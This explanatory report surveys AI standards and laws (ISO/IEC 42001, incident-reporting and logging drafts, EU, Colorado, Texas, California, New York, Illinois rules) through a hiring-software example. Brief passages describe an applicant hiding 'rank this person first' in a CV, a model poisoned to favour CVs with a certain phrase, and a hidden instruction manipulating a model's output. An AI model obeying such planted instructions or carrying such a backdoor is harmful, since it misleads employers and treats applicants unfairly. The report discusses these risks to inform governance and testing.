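| Timestamp | 2026-11-03T09:14:27Z |
| Source | Ranking model, version 4.2, at a retail chain |
| Type of event | A recruiter overrode the software |
| Data | Application 58213 scored 31, below the cut-off of 50. The recruiter invited the applicant because the software had missed a foreign degree |
| Severity | Medium |

If every retail chain kept its log in this form, the supplier could search all the logs and might find that these overrides began with version 4.2. An employer could also compare suppliers. In the next example, recruiters pick rejected applications at random and read them.

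| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the software rejected | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejected applications that recruiters read | 800 | 2,000 |
| Rejections that recruiters overturned | 40 | 80 |
| Overturned, as a share of all rejections | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Overturned, as a share of those read | 5% | 4% |

The two suppliers did about equally well on the applications that recruiters read, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Supplier B's figure is eight times as high when measured as a share of all rejections, but only because recruiters checked far more of its work.

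The last row can be calculated only if both logs include the reviews that changed nothing. Under the draft, each organisation selects which events to log according to risk, so supplier A might log only the overrides. A separate clause sets out required information, which should make logs more alike, but the data structure in the annex is only an example, and even the timestamp is only recommended. Two companies could therefore conform to the standard and still keep logs that are hard to compare.

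There are good reasons for this freedom. According to the draft's introduction, developers often learn what they need to log only once a system is running, and logging costs money and can slow the system down. Logs can also intrude on applicants' privacy. A company that leaves sex and ethnicity out of its log protects applicants if the log leaks, but it then needs other data to find out whether recruiters overturn more rejections of women than of men.

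*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO and IEC supply the technical specification, and the European standard links it to the AI Act so that companies can obtain the presumption of conformity. A supplier that sells only in Texas can use the same log format but gets no comparable legal benefit from it.

### Counting incidents

A more basic problem with incident reports is that the people who collect them do not agree on what an incident is. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two public collections. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC covers events that become public and take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Suppose a recruiter notices that hiring software has rejected everyone with a foreign degree and corrects this before any letters go out.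 This is a near harm under the first definition, but it does not meet the second if nobody outside the company hears of it.

ISO/IEC 25870 should help with this. It began with the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), which has 29 criteria for describing an incident. The OECD asked SC 42 to turn this framework into an international standard. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements in five categories, the largest of which describes the harm. Publication is planned for October 2027.

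The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses. The original proposal was worded more narrowly. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents* gives its scope as reports of incidents "that have occurred".

Common data elements in incident reports would let a regulator look for weaknesses that several products share. If three screening products use the same language model and all misread foreign degrees, the regulator could see the connection, provided each report identified the model. Incident counts would be less useful, since a company that looks hard for incidents will report more than one that does not.

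The standard will not specify who must report an incident, to whom, or how serious an incident must be to require a report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. A rejected applicant could use citizen reporting, but a legislature or agency would have to set it up.

### One requirement in three frameworks

Companies that sell in several countries often use a "crosswalk", a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Dhiman divides ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act into eight shared areas. For data, Dhiman links the data controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 to NIST's Map and Measure functions and Article 10 of the Act. The next table applies this mapping to the screening company's training data, which contains few foreign degrees.

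| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Sets its own requirements for data quality and meets them | Describes the context and evaluates bias | Uses sufficiently representative data and examines it for bias |
| What the rules govern | The organisation's management system | Risk management over the life cycle | Each high-risk system |
| May the company leave this out? | Yes, if it justifies excluding the control | Yes | No |
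| Who can insist on evidence? | A certification body, if the company wants a certificate | A customer, through a contract | Public authorities |

Much of the work overlaps. A single report on where the CVs came from, how many include foreign degrees and how often the software misreads them would be useful under all three frameworks, so the company would not have to run the same test three times.

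However, the "data quality" requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act only partly match. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company could define good data as complete and free of duplicates, and its training data could pass even if foreign degrees appeared in only 1 per cent of it but in 10 per cent of real applications. Under the Act, an authority could argue that such data is not representative enough. Dhiman also pairs the Act's duty to report serious incidents with clauses 9 and 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, which contain no such duty.

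The word "risk" causes similar problems. Under the Act, screening software is high-risk because of its purpose, whereas a company using the NIST framework might measure the risk in context and find it modest. Dhiman sensibly advises companies to record both the legal category and the measured risk, and not to substitute a low measurement for the legal category.

A crosswalk cannot make a certificate legally equivalent to compliance, because it does not give a company the presumption of conformity. Dhiman calls treating a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance a "category error with liability consequences". The error is now easier to make because CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) gives the international text a European number, which does not by itself create the presumption.

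In a Brazilian pilot study, *Operationalizing Regulations into Code*, Quintino, Moura and Calegário (2026) combined ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the AI Act and European and Brazilian data protection law into one method for choosing a language model to write software. They gave each model a weighted score but also set conditions that no score could compensate for, so one local rule could outweigh good results elsewhere.

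In one study, a commercial cloud model handled 15 of 20 security tests safely and did better on regulatory compliance and transparency than a model running on local computers. But the cloud model failed one of the study's conditions because it processed data in Europe without explicit assurance that this was suitable for Brazilians' data under Brazilian law. The local model met that condition but failed another when a hidden instruction manipulated its output. The study covered only two models, and the researchers chose the weights themselves, so it is weak evidence of which kind of model is better, but it supports keeping legal conditions separate from an overall score.

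Using one set of evidence also has a drawback for companies that break the rules. Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that a single AI decision can violate several laws at once and lead to several penalties. The screening company can use one report instead of running two more tests, but that report could also be used as evidence against it in two additional cases.

### Adoption in India, Singapore and China

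India's national edition of ISO/IEC 42001 has the same text as the international one, so Indian and British employers can ask suppliers for certificates based on the same requirements. The United Kingdom has left the EU, but its standards body still belongs to CEN, so the country also has an edition of the new European version. Serbia, also outside the EU, held a national vote on the draft logging standard alongside the international one, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*.

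Singapore's government developed AI Verify, a voluntary framework that combines technical tests with questions about a company's processes, and has published documents that map it to the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The screening company could run the tests for a customer in Singapore and reuse some of the results in a certification audit. AI Verify does not set a pass mark for fairness, so the company would still have to choose one.

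China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45081, but also wrote its own standards for generative AI, with numerical thresholds. A technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 describes a test of at least 1,000 questions, in which at least 90 per cent of a model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. China turned the document into a recommended national standard in 2025.

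The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. The numerical requirements also make compliance easier to check than it is with most SC 42 documents. But the list of unacceptable content includes both discrimination and content that violates "core socialist values", and readers cannot tell from a pass rate which of these the model handled well. Other countries could copy the sampling method even if they did not want the list.

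### Legal defences in Colorado and Texas

Some American legislators have tried to reward companies for following standards voluntarily. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence. In May 2026 the state replaced that law with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law drops the duties to manage risk and assess impacts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It also removes the defences, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes. Losing the defences matters less to companies because many of the duties they covered are gone too.

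The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company x.AI delays them. An employer will have to tell applicants in advance that it uses software to influence the decision. If it rejects someone, it must explain the software's role within 30 days and describe how to request more information, including the product's name, version and developer. The applicant can also ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data, but not the score itself, and to have a person reconsider the decision where commercially reasonable.

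This probably helps a rejected applicant more than a certificate held by the employer's supplier would, since she can now find out which company made the software. It also gives technical standards a new use. Employers and developers must keep records for at least three years, and a log that identifies the software version behind each score would make requests much easier to answer.

Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review requires the company to comply substantially with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

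The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001. A certified company could reasonably argue that the standard qualifies, but it is a management system standard, and courts may want to know how the company actually managed the risk. The certificate alone would not be enough, because the company must also have discovered the violation itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* also describes the clause as a protection for "self-discovery".

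The screening company would rarely need this defence. The Texas law bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group does not prove intent by itself. A 12-point gap for people with career breaks would therefore not be enough to break this law, although federal employment law could still apply. The company has more reason to follow a framework for its customers' sake than for the Texas defence.

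### Trade, and whose preferences travel

Supporters argue that common standards lower trade barriers. Suppose the screening company sells in five countries and each requires its own 8.5-day audit every year, for a total of 42.5 days. If all five accepted one audit and each added a day for local law, the total would be 13.5 days. The saving would matter most to small suppliers, which cannot spread the cost of five audits over thousands of customers. But it depends on buyers and governments accepting the certificate.

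Critics object that a common standard also exports the preferences of the people who write it. In fairness testing, for example, a team that thinks mainly of American law would compare applicants by race and sex, and might not think of caste. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) includes a separate testing protocol for systems used in India and a section on the country's own forms of disadvantage.

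ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe which groups to test for or what limits to apply, so an Indian company is free to test for caste. Defenders can cite this flexibility, which makes the standard easier to adopt in countries with very different laws. But leaving these choices to the company is also a political preference. A country that wants a public authority to set the limit has to provide for that in its own law.

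The objection has less force for data and log formats. Few people in India or the United States would have moral reasons to reject a shared timestamp format, although even a log format can favour some interests by omitting fields that applicants would need. The objection is stronger when a law relies on a text that another body can change. Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so a revision by NIST could alter a Texas company's defence without a vote by the state legislature.

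In a joint statement from Seoul in December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN telecommunications agency, promised to pay more attention to human rights and to involve a wider range of people in AI standards. This responds directly to the critics. However, each country already has a vote in SC 42, and poorer countries often find it harder to pay experts to spend years on a draft. Funding those experts would probably change the texts more than another general commitment to inclusion.

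## 2024 to 2026: Generative models, agents and the pace of standard-setting

When experts spend years on a draft, the technology may also change before the text is published. ISO and IEC published their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later, and by October 2023 SC 42 had registered an amendment to add terms for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

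The vocabulary of AI standards is easier to update than the assumptions behind them. Most assume that a system has a stated purpose, that somebody knows where people will use it, and that one company is responsible for it. Applicant-screening software from a specialist supplier fits these assumptions fairly well, but a general chatbot that a shop manager uses to sort CVs doesn't.

### Purpose, context and provider

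A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act assesses its system against an intended use. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft amendment, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, "a wide range of tasks". The developer of such a model could test 200 uses in ten languages for every new version and still miss one, such as a shop manager asking it to pick the best five of 60 CVs.

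The context is even harder to define when the model works as an agent that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Suppose an employer tells an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent reads the CVs, looks up the applicants online, writes to some of them and books interviews. Online, it may find a post about an applicant's illness, which no test file contained and which the employer may not be allowed to consider.

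Raza and colleagues therefore evaluate an agent's complete sequence of actions, including its use of tools and its recovery from errors, whereas they judge an ordinary language model by its output. Testing only single steps can greatly overstate an agent's reliability. If an agent takes 20 steps per applicant, gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it handles only 82 per cent of applicants without an error (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

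Responsibility is also spread across more companies. One firm trains the model, another builds the agent, a third supplies the search tool, and the employer writes the instructions. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A retail chain that sets up a chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for risk management, technical documentation and monitoring of a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

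ISO/IEC 42001 is better suited than a product test to AI systems that involve several companies and many uses. Its control on dividing responsibilities between suppliers and customers applies to four companies as well as to two, and each organisation can base its risk assessment on what it does with the model. But a management system doesn't produce test results, so organisations still need to get them elsewhere.

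### What SC 42 is drafting

ISO's catalogue for June 2026 lists six SC 42 projects that deal directly with generative AI or with attacks on AI systems.

| Document | Subject | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms for generative AI | Enquiry vote closed |
| Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 23053 | Generative AI within the committee's framework for machine learning systems | Enquiry vote closed |
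| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI | Committee draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Registered as a project |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of systems that answer text prompts with text | Registered as a project |
| ISO/IEC 25590 | Guidance on the quality of generated output | Registered as a project |

The amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms such as "token", "prompt" and "large language model". It defines "generative AI" as research and development, and calls the product a "generative AI system". Read literally under these definitions, a contract that banned "generative AI" would prohibit a supplier's research but not its chatbot.

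The definition of a prompt covers any input that gives a system overarching instructions on how to process its input, whoever wrote them. If an applicant hides "rank this person first" in a CV, that text could count as a prompt, just as the employer's instructions do. Anyone writing a security requirement would therefore have to specify whose instructions the system should follow.

The draft also describes AI alignment as the effort to bring a system's use and outcomes into line with people's values and expectations. Like the standard's definition of trustworthiness, this description leaves open whose expectations count when people disagree.

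TS 25568 will go into more practical detail. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, describes a project with the same title that China is drafting with several other countries. The risks it lists include deepfakes and "poisoned" models. For an employer, these could mean an applicant who uses someone else's face in a video interview, or a model that an attacker has trained to favour CVs containing a certain phrase. Xinhua calls the project the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI, but the document will offer only guidance.

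Red-teaming results depend on how many attempts the testers make, a basic measurement problem that TS 42119-7, the specification on red-teaming, has to solve. Suppose each attempt to trick a model succeeds one time in 100, independently of the others. An attacker who tries ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance. A supplier could truthfully report any of these figures. Unless the specification requires testers to state how many attempts they made and whether they could learn from the failures, their results will be hard to compare.

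No title in the catalogue mentions agents. ISO/IEC 22989 has defined an AI agent since 2022, but the definition is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. The closest project to a standard on agents is probably ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, which was at the final draft stage in June 2026. TS 42119-8 covers text input and text output, so judging by its title, it would help an employer assess the emails an agent writes to applicants but not the agent's decision to send them.

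### An amendment that takes more than three years

SC 42 registered the vocabulary amendment on 27 October 2023, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*. Six months later, at a meeting in Seoul, the committee gave it a 36-month schedule and the target dates in the next table. The committee also asked for the amendment to be free to read, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

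| Step | Target set in April 2024 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Committee draft | 26 October 2025 | 21 October 2024 |
| Enquiry vote | None given | 25 August to 17 November 2025 |
| Publication | 26 October 2026 | 17 March 2027, as planned for the European edition |

ISO still listed the amendment at the enquiry stage in June 2026. ISO and CEN voted on the draft in parallel, so the international edition will probably appear around the same time as the European one, nearly five months late. The amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), had the same targets and has the same planned date in March 2027.

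The drafters circulated the committee draft a year ahead of schedule. The delay came later, in the 16 months the plan now allows between the end of the enquiry vote and publication, so faster drafting would not have prevented it. SC 42 started on the second amendment before the first was finished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* gives its registration date as 26 October 2025, three weeks before voting on Amendment 1 closed.

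AI capabilities advanced much faster over the same period. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the "time horizon" of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software.

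If that rate held for 36 months, task length would double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. A model that could manage one-hour tasks at the start of a project would manage tasks of about six months' full-time work by the end. METR's own figures cover a shorter period. They were about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Because the task sets differ, the figures give only a rough idea of the growth, and nobody knows whether the pace will last another three years.

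A vocabulary becomes outdated much more slowly than models improve. "Token" and "prompt" are still useful words, and the draft's definition of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, does not depend on how capable the network is. Rules that rely on what models can do become outdated much faster. Suppose a standard drafted in March 2025 had required a person to approve any agent task that would take a human more than eight hours, on the assumption that such tasks would be rare. By November 2026 the rule could have covered much ordinary programming work, and companies would have had to hire reviewers or ignore it.

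### The EU code of practice

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for these duties by October 2026. It had requested standards for high-risk systems, but those were late.

A code of practice fills the gap for now. Independent experts prepared it with companies, researchers and civil society between September 2024 and July 2025. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of a general-purpose model, and the third, on safety and security, is for those whose models pose a "systemic risk", such as helping with large cyberattacks. Most of the leading American developers signed the whole code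 in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The European Commission compares the code to harmonised standards but says that only standards give a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code therefore has good evidence of compliance, but an authority does not have to presume that it complies.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the safety chapter requires a developer to define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable, but lets the developer set the limits itself. The code also requires the developer to divide responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In practice, a board committee might oversee the risk that a model helps hackers, the head of research might own it,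 a risk team might monitor it, and internal auditors might check the others' work. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

That report came out 15 months after the code. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the commitment, as a lawyer would with a statute, and turns the result into a checklist. Some of the time saved in drafting has therefore gone into working out what the text means. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because developers had something to follow in the meantime.

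Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the code before requesting standards, and that this delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. That estimate is plausible, because a standard requested in early 2027 would be ready in 2030 at the pace of EN 18286, or in 2033 at the average European pace.

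### NIST's drafts and developers' own frameworks

In the United States, NIST has tried to shorten the start of the process. Under a pilot programme that began in 2025, its staff collect suggestions from the public, write a "zero draft" and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included testing and the documentation of models and data. This could save an international committee a year of debate before it has a draft, but it would not shorten the ballots or the stages after them, where the vocabulary amendment was delayed.

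NIST also moved earlier on agents than SC 42 did. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure them, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards that includes security and identity. Identity matters when, for example, an applicant's agent writes to an employer's agent to withdraw a job application. The employer's agent must be able to check that the applicant authorised the message, and the applicant needs a record if she did not.

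Developers can act faster than standards committees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks in 2023 or 2024 that set out dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each capability would require. A company can revise its framework in weeks when a new risk appears.

A company can also weaken its own safety framework in weeks. The version of OpenAI's framework published in April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must meet certain conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change. But a safeguard that depends on competitors' behaviour gives the least protection during a race, when people outside the company would most want it. An ISO committee could not drop a requirement so quickly, because it would need another round of votes.

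### California, New York and Illinois

Some American states have made these company frameworks enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework and comply with it. They must describe their approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard or require a certificate. Developers can mention an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but having one does not give them a legal defence.

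SB 53 also requires the developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, but lets the developer choose them. The law works much like a management system standard, which also holds a company to rules the company sets for itself. But under SB 53 the state can fine a developer that breaks its own rules, whereas an auditor can only withhold a certificate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The act sets precise limits for reporting times and company size, which legislators can choose without a science of evaluation, but it sets no comparable limit on how dangerous a model may be.

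The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer ran the tests that its framework promised, but needs an external standard to judge whether those tests were good enough. SC 42 is unlikely to have one ready in time. If the red-teaming specification takes 36 months from June 2026, it will appear in mid-2029, after the first audits. Until then, auditors will most likely judge the tests against the developer's own framework, unless the state or the auditing profession writes something better.

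### Standardise now, wait, or standardise the reporting

Supporters of early standards argue that companies already sell these systems, so a rough minimum standard is better than none. Buyers could write it into contracts, and the auditors in Illinois could check companies against it. China's test of at least 1,000 questions shows that a committee can set a pass mark for generative models.

These tests may not measure what people care about. Raza and colleagues note that a model can score differently depending on whether testers read the probabilities it assigns to each answer or the text it writes, so a pass mark means little until the scoring method is specified. Test questions can also leak into training data. Their framework discards a benchmark's result if the measured contamination, or overlap between the two, reaches 0.40. Tests also become too easy as models improve. The framework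 dates from September 2026, but its main test of mathematical reasoning is a 2021 collection of school problems that the leading models had almost completely solved by 2024. If a standard had made that test compulsory, nearly every new model would now pass it.

A poor test does more damage in a harmonised standard than in a voluntary one, because authorities would have to presume that a model that passed it complied with the law. The Commission therefore has good reason to be careful with numbers.

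The immaturity of evaluation science is a weaker reason to delay all standards. Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities become harder to measure as they grow, so evaluation science may still look immature in 2030. Meanwhile, developers would keep choosing their own tests and limits, and the longer they did so, the harder it would be for a standards committee to ask for anything different.

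A narrower approach is to standardise process and reporting first and set pass marks later. A developer would have to plan its tests before running them, state the model version, the number of attempts and the tools available, keep the results, and name the person who approved the release. These requirements would still apply after several generations of models. They would also let outsiders see when two developers had reported the same 1 per cent result but one had made ten attempts per attack and the other 1,000.

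A known weakness of reporting standards is that a developer could follow them, report an alarming result and release the model anyway. An employer who reads such a report about hiring software might buy a different product. The victim of a cyberattack that a model made possible had no such choice, so a reporting standard needs a regulator or legislature willing to act on the reports.

On current evidence, process and reporting are the best place to start, along with a few minimum requirements that do not depend on immature tests. A committee can set these requirements without knowing how capable next year's agents will be. It can require that a person can stop an agent, that the agent's log identifies who gave each instruction, and that the agent asks before doing something it cannot undo, such as sending 59 rejection letters in the case of the employer's agent.
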